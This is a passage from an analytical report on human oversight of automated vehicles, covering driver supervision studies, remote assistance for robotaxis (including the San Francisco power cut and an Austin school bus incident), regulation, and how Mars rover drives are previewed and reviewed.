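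In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the test car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The remaining 76 drivers received clearer instructions and reminders to watch the road, and the test car did not brake or warn them. These drivers watched the road, but 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

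Training did not solve the problem. Sixty of the drivers had taken a 30-minute lesson, with videos, explaining that the car could not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them still crashed. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not solve it either. Nine of the 30 drivers whom the car reminded to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without that requirement. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, also report that a hands-on-wheel rule made no difference to 76 drivers in the same kind of test, and that drivers with high trust tended to respond later. The number of drivers and the set-up are identical, so the paper may be a closer look at the same people and should probably not count as a second confirmation. The rule may fail partly because touching a wheel is different from steering. In manual driving,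 the eyes continuously guide the hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, describes how automated steering breaks that link.

The drivers who crashed had wrongly predicted what the car would do, and several explained that they had expected it to brake or steer. This failure resembles automation bias more than complacency. Those who crashed had rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. The participants worked for the manufacturer and knew that they were in a test with staff aboard, which may have made them trust the car more than they would on a public road. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how often the same thing would happen in ordinary traffic.

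Calibrated trust would not have been enough either, unless the drivers also weighed the consequences. A driver who believed there was a 90% chance that the car would steer round the bag should still brake if hitting it would be more than nine times as bad as braking unnecessarily. A collision would easily be that much worse if the object might be a stationary car.

These results support plan previews, because a driver who knew the car was going to continue straight on would have had a reason to act. But an announcement would probably not have told her this, because a car that fails to detect a bag has no manoeuvre to announce. Drivers who have heard a message before every manoeuvre for half an hour may even take silence to mean that all is well.

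A path drawn continuously has a better chance, since it would run straight through the bag. But it is uncertain whether anyone would read it correctly in three seconds. The line would look the same as it had for the previous half hour, and a driver who expected the car to steer might expect the line to bend at any moment. One driver who crashed recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it. The cue would be clearer if the line always covered a fixed period, such as the next five seconds, and drivers knew this. A line passing through an object three seconds away would then mean that the car's current planned path would hit it.

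### The experiment that is missing

Sorted by what the researchers measured, the results look like this.

| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Comfort | Hearing both what and why made drivers feel worse (Koo and colleagues); advance notice did not reliably reduce anxiety (Du and colleagues) |
| Trust | Advance notice raised it (Du and colleagues); false explanations lowered confidence in identical driving (Kaufman and colleagues) |
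| Understanding | Coloured objects improved awareness of the scene, in the summary by Colley and colleagues |
| Takeover speed | Uncertainty bars led to earlier takeovers, in the same summary |
| Stopping a wrong manoeuvre | 55 of 76 drivers avoided a crash, with no announced plan to check (Victor and colleagues) |

None of these teams announced or displayed a wrong manoeuvre and then counted how many drivers stopped it. Kaufman and colleagues tested false messages with sound driving, and Victor and colleagues tested a dangerous course with no message about it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, notes a broader lack of basic data on how drivers react when an assistance system reaches its limits, particularly in bends and when the car brakes for no reason.

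Part of the reason studies tend to measure trust rather than crashes is that crash studies need many more participants. A driver is on guard after one staged failure, so each participant provides roughly one useful observation. If a preview halved the crash rate in Victor and colleagues' test, from 28% to 14%, researchers would need about 130 drivers with the preview and 130 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A questionnaire study can detect a change in trust with 32 people, because each person rates every version of the car.

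The same drivers would also need to encounter correct manoeuvres that look strange, such as crossing a lane marking to pass a parked van, so that researchers could measure false rejections. The failure would have to come late in the drive, because participants in Victor and colleagues' study had half an hour of nearly faultless driving to learn to trust the car.

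## How do remote staff approve plans for driverless taxis?

A driver who supervises her own car can object to any manoeuvre because she is present for all of them. Remote staff at Waymo and Tesla deal with a taxi only after its software or, at Tesla, a passenger requests help. If the software has high confidence in a wrong plan, it sends no request, and remote staff get no plan to reject.

### One request from start to finish

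Suppose a Waymo taxi reaches roadworks where some cones have fallen over, and its software can't determine which of two lanes is closed. The software sends a request to Waymo's remote staff. McNamara, who runs Waymo's operations, told Senator Markey in February 2026 that the software sends requests when more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without it. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch the cars between requests.

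The agent can view live video from the car's outside cameras, a 3D drawing of what the software perceives, and a recording of the last few moments, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which McNamara still cited in 2026. The video doesn't depend on what the software perceives, so the agent can still find a worker standing behind the cones if the drawing leaves him out. But the drawing is probably quicker to read than several camera feeds, so an agent in a hurry may rely on it alone.

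The agent then answers, perhaps by marking the right-hand lane as closed. In harder cases, she can request a particular lane or propose a path. The car's software compares her answer with its latest sensor readings before the car moves. In one example McNamara described, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, and the agent proposed a path back into the lane. May Mobility's software can also adjust or delay what an agent suggests. These checks don't always work. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

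Waymo's software settles most requests itself, for instance after the scene has changed, so often nobody needs to answer. If the software can't settle the question and no answer comes, the vehicle's response depends on the company and the situation. An Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano. A Motional taxi remains stopped, and the company may send someone to it. A Waymo taxi that loses its connection looks for a place to pull over.

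When a Waymo taxi asks for confirmation at a traffic light without power, however, it waits for the answer. Waymo therefore requires consent for some requests and lets the software go ahead on its own for others. A passenger could not easily tell which rule applied.

### Questions, proposed plans and proposed paths

The companies describe three kinds of exchange, and they give the agent very different work.

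| Exchange | Example | Who checks the plan | What a careless agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software asks a question about the scene | Which lane do these cones close? (Waymo) | The software makes its own plan from the answer | Guess |
| The software proposes a plan | Approve this route round the blockage? (Motional, May Mobility) | The agent | Approve without looking |
| The agent proposes a path | Drive round the obstacle along this line (Waymo, Zoox) | The software | Draw a poor path |

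Only the middle row includes a plan preview for approval. When Motional's software proposes a plan, the agent can approve it with almost no effort, so this exchange is the most prone to rubber-stamping. An agent who has to draw a path can't rubber-stamp it because she has to work out a solution herself, but this takes more time.

An agent who answers a question about the scene doesn't have to see the resulting plan. She might correctly report that the cones close the right lane, and the software might then choose a bad way to move into the left lane. In that case nobody has approved the manoeuvre, even though the agent contributed to the decision.

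Some questions put to remote staff are in effect requests for approval. When a traffic light is out, Waymo's software may ask an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross. The question is about the scene, but only one plan is being considered, and the agent can allow or delay it. If the answer is nearly always yes, the agent may start saying yes out of habit.

Companies also use more than one kind of exchange between remote staff and vehicles. Motional's remote agents can replace a proposed plan with one of their own, and Waymo's do tasks ranging from checking whether someone is in the car to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

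### Tesla's remote control

Tesla, which has run a driverless taxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its staff more power. Its policy director, Karen Steakley, told Markey that they may change a car's path and send it commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a new waypoint or a system reboot. As a last resort, they may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. If the software grants access, they can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Steakley said this lets a car in an awkward position get out of the way without waiting for someone to collect it.

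Some Chinese companies, including Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, employ remote operators who can drive the cars, according to *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026). Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training.

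Delay matters much more in remote driving than in choosing a path. If video reaches the operator 300 milliseconds late, a car moving at 10 mph is already about 1.3 metres past the position shown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows direct driving at up to 10 mph, did not disclose its delay.

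When a remote agent proposes a path, the car's software steers along it and reacts to traffic, so delayed video does less harm than it would if the agent were steering, provided the software notices what has changed. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that specifies how long a delay is dangerous for this kind of assistance. If the software keeps rejecting the proposed paths, an agent who can only suggest them cannot move the car, whereas a Tesla operator can.

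### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the letters with answers that Markey's office later obtained. The delays are one-way transmission times and do not include the agent's thinking time.

| Company | What staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Withheld | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7¾ hours |
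| Motional | Approve or suggest plans | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Withheld | 7½ hours at the desk |
| Waymo | Answer questions, choose lanes, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
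| Zoox | Assess scenes, suggest paths | United States | At worst 333 ms | Not given |

Waymo gave the most detail about scale, reporting about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the fleet covers over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. McNamara wrote that the average time between a car's request and the agent's answer is "a matter of seconds". He didn't give a worst case, although Markey had asked for one.

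Markey's office argues that Waymo's staff in the Philippines, about half of the total, add risk because their connection is slower. McNamara had told the senator that the route through the network matters far more than distance, since Waymo's two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The extra delay is only 100 milliseconds. If an agent takes ten seconds to decide, far more can change in that time than while the picture is being sent, and the car's software has to check for those changes wherever the agent is.

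The objection about licences is stronger. Waymo requires its Philippine staff to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them on local road rules, but they need not have passed a US driving test. Judging whether cones close a lane requires knowing how American road crews place them. Training could cover this, though an outsider can't judge how well it does.

All seven companies withheld how often their staff intervene. McNamara argued that people can learn little about the driving software from the raw number of requests, because the software resolves most of them itself. That may be right, but the number also matters for judging the staff, because someone who answers 20 requests an hour can examine each one more carefully than someone who answers 100.

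Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Agents who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and must retrain before they return to live work. Team leaders also review a sample of their requests. Fear of mistakes should make agents careful and the time measure should make them quick, but the letter doesn't give the weight of each measure. May Mobility reviews its records for requests that staff could have handled better and turns them into training simulations. This could help with rare errors, because agents would practise on situations they might otherwise meet once a year.

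### How many requests can 70 people answer?

The disclosed figures give an upper limit on human review if we assume that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. One agent could then answer 120 requests an hour, and 70 agents could answer 8,400, or 2.8 for each of the 3,000 cars. At Waymo's reported weekly totals, the limit is about 3.5 requests per ride, or one every 2.8 miles.

The limit falls as handling time rises. The same staff could answer 8.4 requests per car per hour at 10 seconds each, but only 0.7 at two minutes each.

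The true number of answers must be lower. Agents take breaks, and certification limits who can take each request. The 70 also include Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing. Requests also arrive at uneven intervals, so staff who were busy every second would have a queue most of the time.

So remote staff can't be approving every manoeuvre. A taxi in a city may change lanes, turn or yield dozens of times an hour, and at most a few of those decisions reach a person. Remote approval can check only the cases that the software selects as doubtful. The calculation doesn't show how close Waymo is to the limit, because Waymo withheld its request rate.

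Waymo plans its remote staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works if requests are mostly unrelated, as when one car encounters fallen cones and another encounters a parked fire engine. It fails when a single event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car can cross. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

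The first lights failed at about noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside his flat, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to collect him.

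Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo warned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it isn't a count of cars stuck waiting for an agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day.

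Such a queue could form if taxis sent requests faster than agents could answer them. Even if all 70 agents had dealt only with the 829 cars in the area, they could have answered about one request per car every six minutes. A taxi that crossed a dark junction every two minutes and sent a request each time would have sent three times that many.

A car waiting for an answer doesn't reach another junction, which limits the queue. If all 829 cars had been waiting at once with one request each, the last would have had its answer in about six minutes. For a car to wait two minutes, about 280 requests would have to be ahead of it, a number equal to a third of the cars. If that many weren't waiting at the same time, requests took longer than 30 seconds or fewer than 70 people could answer them. Waymo has not published enough to tell which explanation is right, and the staffing figure dates from two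 months later.

City dispatchers also called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). San Francisco's mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. The company said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

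This change moves from consent towards letting the software act alone, much like Tesla's decision to make lane-change confirmation optional. It may well be right, because if agents almost always said yes, the requests were causing traffic jams and adding very little safety. But Waymo's two accounts of the power cut don't include how often agents refused a crossing or how many of those refusals were justified, so outsiders can't work out how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

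### Does giving advice count as driving?

The companies say their remote staff do not drive the cars. McNamara wrote that the car's software performs all of the "dynamic driving task", the industry's term for the real-time work of steering, braking and responding to traffic. He said agents only provide information and have no part in avoiding collisions. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving.

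That best practice came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Interiano wrote that Aurora "led the charge" in creating its definitions. The audit is good evidence that Waymo does what the industry calls assistance, but it can't show whether the industry defined assistance appropriately.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a remote agent can do some of the driving even if software turns the wheels. His example is an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light, because seeing the light is part of driving. He adds that being "in charge" of a task is different from performing all of it. When Waymo described an agent's answer as just one additional input, he replied that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's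 computer.

Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car could be described as switching to driver assistance for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. On that view, someone in the remote centre would briefly have a supervising driver's duties, which raises questions about licences and legal responsibility that don't arise under the companies' description.

Miller thinks it is misplaced to criticise driverless taxis for relying on remote help. He points out that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and lorry drivers ask fleet managers about the weather, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. He argues that a car that never asked for help would either freeze in unfamiliar situations or proceed overconfidently. He faults the industry for saying little about its remote staff, and thinks that staff in other countries are harder to hold accountable.

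Miller's comparison fits some requests better than others. A dispatcher who warns of a closed road is giving advice that the driver can check when she gets there, but dispatchers don't tell drivers whether the light ahead is green. An agent's answer about a light can fairly be called advice if the car's cameras can confirm it. If the car sent the request because its software couldn't read the light, it has little with which to check the reply, and the agent's judgement effectively decides whether the car goes. Koopman is persuasive about those cases. Other requests, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car, don't involve driving at all.

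After answering a request, a Waymo agent returns to the pool and takes one from another car, whereas a driver who misjudges a junction is still in the car and can brake.

### Rules on remote staff

California adopted the most detailed of these rules on 28 April 2026. The state distinguishes a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice or sets new goals for it. Approving a plan therefore counts as assistance, while steering a taxi out of a junction at 10 mph would count as remote driving. Koopman's traffic-light example would presumably count as assistance too.

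In California, remote assistants must have a driving licence, training and certification, and must be able to immobilise the vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop. These requirements cover commercial service as well as testing, under section 228.06 of the text that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted. The DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its Philippine staff.

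California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also requires companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds, on a dedicated telephone line that became compulsory on 1 July 2026. This addresses the 53-minute hold, but the limit doesn't cover cars waiting for an agent. A company short of staff in the next blackout might have to answer the fire brigade first and leave its taxis waiting longer.

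More than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops in December would fall outside the new reporting duties. Companies must report an "immobilization", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an agent's approval and then drives off doesn't qualify. The Public Utilities Commission's older measure, a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help, is better suited to detecting queues. Waymo objected to that measure because nobody can always be certain that the help was necessary.

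No federal standards for remote assistance existed when Markey's office wrote its report. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to update its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and asked for comments on remote assistance among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The agency is also paying for a three-year project to prepare national performance standards with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, whose programme produced the industry's definition of remote assistance.

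NHTSA has more direct power over Zoox because its taxis need exemptions from some vehicle standards. Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote that an earlier exemption for demonstrations expressly permitted remote guidance and required training and reporting. The commercial exemption of July 2026 lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that it can update as the technology develops, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The agency could in principle use these authorisations to set conditions for remote staff.

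China's draft national standard of February 2026 required Level 4 vehicles, which need no person ready to take over, to operate without human intervention but allowed remote assistance from a control centre, according to electrive's *China introduces new regulations for autonomous driving* (2026). The final standard is mandatory and also covers Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must take over on request. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*.

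## Does the car's own check make up for a wrong approval?

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that the car's software can catch a remote agent's wrong answer before the car moves, according to his office, but they worded it differently. Zoox's Nalevanko wrote that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the staff member had been working from outdated pictures. McNamara wrote only that Waymo's software can reject a suggestion if it deems this appropriate. A single counterexample would disprove Nalevanko's claim, but McNamara's could be true even if Waymo's software had followed bad advice many times.

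### The school bus in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms (the signs that swing out from the driver's side) were extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

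The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the next moments from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report whose details may change. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. Waymo's software sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed, making six vehicles in total. No crash occurred.

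The software had correctly decided to stop, and the agent's answer reversed that decision. Under the rule of consent, the car had waited safely until a person let it proceed. But the agent had not approved a plan the way Motional's staff do. The agent was asked about the scene, and the NTSB doesn't mention whether the agent's screen also showed what the car would do after a "No". The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could have referred to either.

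The NTSB had not determined why the agent erred. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video because of a slow connection, but neither explanation looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the staff whom Waymo allows to work on a foreign licence are overseas. Waymo's usual delay within the United States is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so even video that arrived a second late should have shown the same signals.

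*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that other cars passing the bus prompted the software's question, although the NTSB's own account gives no reason. If Shepardson is right, drivers who were breaking the law made the software less certain, and they could have led the agent to the same wrong conclusion. Human-factors specialists would also want to know how long the agent looked and how often the correct answer to this question is "No".

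The final report will probably not appear before 2027. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the inquiry began in January that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* said it could take up to 24.

### Why the two checks fail together

Suppose agents answer one request in 100 wrongly. If the software caught nine in ten wrong answers of every kind, the car would act on a wrong answer once in 1,000 requests. But suppose 80% of the wrong answers concern what the software was uncertain about, and it catches none of those. Even if it still caught nine in ten of the rest, the car would act on about eight wrong answers in 1,000 requests, which is not much better than the ten it would act on with no check.

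The software is bound to be weak on the point it asks about, because it sends the question when its own evidence doesn't settle the matter. If e is the agent's error rate, a "No" should change the software's odds that the signals are on as follows:

new odds = old odds × e / (1 − e)

The table applies this formula to an agent who is wrong 1% of the time, whether the signals are on or off.

| Software's estimate that the signals are on, before asking | After the agent answers "No" |
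|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

If the software is only 50% sure before it asks, it should rely almost completely on the agent's answer, because otherwise it would gain nothing by asking. It has good reason to reject the answer only when it was already nearly certain, so the car's check is strongest on requests where it had little need to ask.

Waymo's software sometimes asks for help when it could proceed without it. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a road safety forum that a car at a dark traffic light should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without waiting for an answer, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). A car that can act on its own assessment can also compare that assessment with an agent's answer. On Oltorf Street, the software evidently wasn't confident enough in its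 assessment of the bus to overrule the agent.

Software could still be cautious while treating its agents' answers as reliable. If illegally passing a bus that is loading children is more than 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, even a 1% chance that the signals are on is enough reason to wait. Waymo has not published how its software combines an agent's answer with the car's own readings, or whether it requires more certainty near a school bus than near a row of cones.

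The table also overstates the agent's reliability, because it assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's difficulties. She sees the scene through the car's own cameras, so low sun or a lorry blocking the view can cause her and the software to fail at the same moment. She also receives only the cases in which the software has low confidence, so she is likely to be wrong more often than on an average street scene. Bad light doesn't seem to explain the Austin error, since the NTSB recorded clear weather and daylight.

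The car's check works much better on things that nobody asked about and that the software perceives well. In McNamara's example, a cyclist is about to cross the route an agent suggested. The software could detect her whether or not the agent had noticed her, so its check was independent of the agent's. But the route may have been sound when the agent suggested it, so the example shows the software delaying a usable suggestion. It doesn't show the software overruling a wrong answer to its own question.

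### A red light in San Francisco

In an earlier case, the car's check seems to have both succeeded and failed within a few seconds. In January 2024, a Waymo car stopped at a red light in San Francisco, then started to move forward before the light changed. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the stationary car. The vehicles did not touch, and Waymo reported no injuries. This account comes from Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024).

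Waymo did not explain in that report why the car moved on red, and did not mention a remote agent. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, published a short note, *A serious Waymo incident turned out to be a mistake*, that attributed the incident it describes to a remote assistance operator's mistake. Readers were commenting on the note by late March 2024, so he may well have meant the red-light case, but the note doesn't identify the incident.

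If an agent did tell the car to go, the software accepted a wrong instruction about the light and then reacted correctly to the moped. This is what we would expect if the car's check is good at detecting moving objects but poor at catching people's mistakes about signals. The car's braking prevented a collision, but the rider also had to brake for a car that should not have been there, and fell.

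Waymo made a similar argument about school buses in a December 2025 recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It said that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people remained fully functional while cars were driving past stopped buses, and that no collisions had occurred. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's answer about the signals, but sensors can't see a child through a bus. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, as Shepardson also reported. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking probably spared her a much worse injury. But the car still hit her, whereas a stop arm keeps traffic still so that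 nobody has to rely on a car braking in time.

Crash records are a poor place to look for wrong advice. Waymo's 2024 report lists the type of driver or operator as "None", and the Austin incident would not appear in crash data because nobody crashed. Tesla's remote driving is a different arrangement. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* cites Electrek's count, based on NHTSA's crash data, of five collisions while Tesla's staff were driving robotaxis remotely.

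### How often does the check work?

None of the companies that answered Markey, including Waymo, has published how many wrong answers its cars have rejected. Waymo could presumably count them, since it grades its agents on correctness and so must have some record of their wrong answers.

The public cases are also a skewed sample, because people on the street don't notice when a car rejects a bad answer and stays where it is. If the answer was about a school bus, they would just see a car waiting for the bus. So we can't tell from one known failure whether the software misses one wrong answer in two or one in 500. But that failure does show that the companies' assurance to Markey was too strong, at least for Waymo, because the car followed wrong advice about a signal in plain view.

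Waymo's software had mishandled school buses before anyone in Novi answered a question about one. In its recall notice, Waymo said that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After a stop for a school bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus, or another vehicle with priority, and make it drive on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour. It finished installing a fix in all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on Oltorf Street.

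The fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the path over waiting. Waymo mentioned other improvements around school buses in the same notice, but said nothing about answers from remote staff. A car with the fix could still pass a bus if an agent told it that the signals were off, as happened in January. According to Shepardson, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law, and Waymo refused.

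In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that examined the filing, adds in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

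Citations also depend on someone noticing the violation. Koopman says most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on bystanders. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, he estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than people, but he gave no rate. Both claims are therefore hard to check, and both cover illegal passings from any cause.

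NHTSA may be able to tell remote staff's errors from the software's. In December 2025 it asked Waymo for the criteria that the software and remote staff use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for video of any remote assistance in the incidents, and for drawings of the paths the cars had planned and the movements they had predicted for other road users. The request covered incidents up to 3 December 2025, before the one on Oltorf Street. The same records for the later incidents would show how many began with a person's wrong answer and how many with the software's own mistake.

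## How are Mars rover drives reviewed before they are sent?

A Mars rover can't get help from people within seconds, as a driverless taxi usually can. A radio signal takes between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on how far apart the planets are (Maimone, 2009, *Planetary Rover Systems*). On its record one-day drive, NASA's Perseverance rover covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours 24 minutes (JPL, 2025, *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*). At that pace and with the longest delay, it would travel about 65 metres between sending a picture of a sand trap and receiving an order to stop.

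The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that runs the rovers, plans at least a day's driving in advance and sends the commands together. This is control by consent, but a single approval covers hours of driving. After transmission, only checks already in the rover's commands and software can stop a bad drive.

### One planning day

JPL engineers published detailed accounts of this work for Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed in January 2004. During the original mission, planners on Earth had 19.5 hours for each Martian day (about 24 hours 40 minutes), according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues. In that time they had to study the latest data, choose the next day's activities, write the commands and check them.

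Drivers began with the rover's newest pictures, which software turned into a three-dimensional model of the surrounding ground. They then planned the drive in the Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program (RSVP), which its developers, Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues, describe in *The Best of Both Worlds*. RSVP had two linked views. One listed every command with its numbers, and the other animated a model of the rover carrying out the commands on the terrain. A driver could move the model rover to a spot and add a command that amounted to "go here", which then appeared in the list. A day's plan usually had more than 100 commands for each rover and sometimes as many as 500.

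To animate a drive, the software must calculate how the rover would sit on uneven ground. Tech Briefs' *Algorithm Computes Kinematics of a Rover on Rocky Terrain* describes a method that uses the shape of the ground to compute the positions of the wheels and suspension and the position and orientation of the body. If the left wheels climb a rock, for example, the simulated rover leans to the right, and drivers can compare the lean with the permitted tilt.

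The list view automatically checked that every number in every command was within its valid range, while the animation software simulated driving and arm movements to look for collisions and for joints bent too far. In one plan, the software reported that a command to rotate the tools at the end of the arm would cause a collision. Even an experienced driver could tell little from the five joint angles in the list, but the picture showed one instrument about to hit the rover's own forearm.

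The automatic checks also missed a mistake in the arm's speed. A driver had typed 0.1 instead of 1.0, which set the joints to a tenth of their maximum speed. The arm in the animation suddenly became very slow, and the driver found the wrong number in the list. The preview worked because the driver knew how fast the arm should move and the simulation had all the information needed to show the error.

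RSVP also coloured the terrain green where it was very safe, yellow where it was less safe and red where hazards were likely. Pale blue marked places with no data, such as ground that the rover's solar panels had hidden from its cameras. The colours came from a copy of the software that the rover used to assess hazards, so they helped drivers predict how the rover would react to the ground. Any weakness in that software would also affect the map, so drivers couldn't use the map as a second opinion and had only the original pictures as independent evidence.

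The team reviewed the animation first and the detailed commands later. This order made sense because someone who had just watched the rover back away from a rock could look for the command that made it do so. The animation left out commands with no visible effect, such as those for heaters, so the reviewers also needed the command list.

After the drive, the team could compare the rover's actual movements with the plan. NASA Tech Briefs' *Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program* (2005) describes how RSVP stored the rover's predicted states for comparison with telemetry (the measurements the rover sends back), and could play back both the rehearsal and the real run. If the plan predicted 10 metres of progress and the rover covered only 8, drivers would have reason to expect slippery ground the next day.

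Maxwell and colleagues found that a predicted camera view of a trench was practically identical to the picture Opportunity later took, which is good evidence that the software modelled positions and angles well. But they acknowledge that nobody had tried to measure the benefit of combining the two views. Their evidence consists of anecdotes from people who built the tool, so we can't use it to estimate what share of errors the tool helps people catch.

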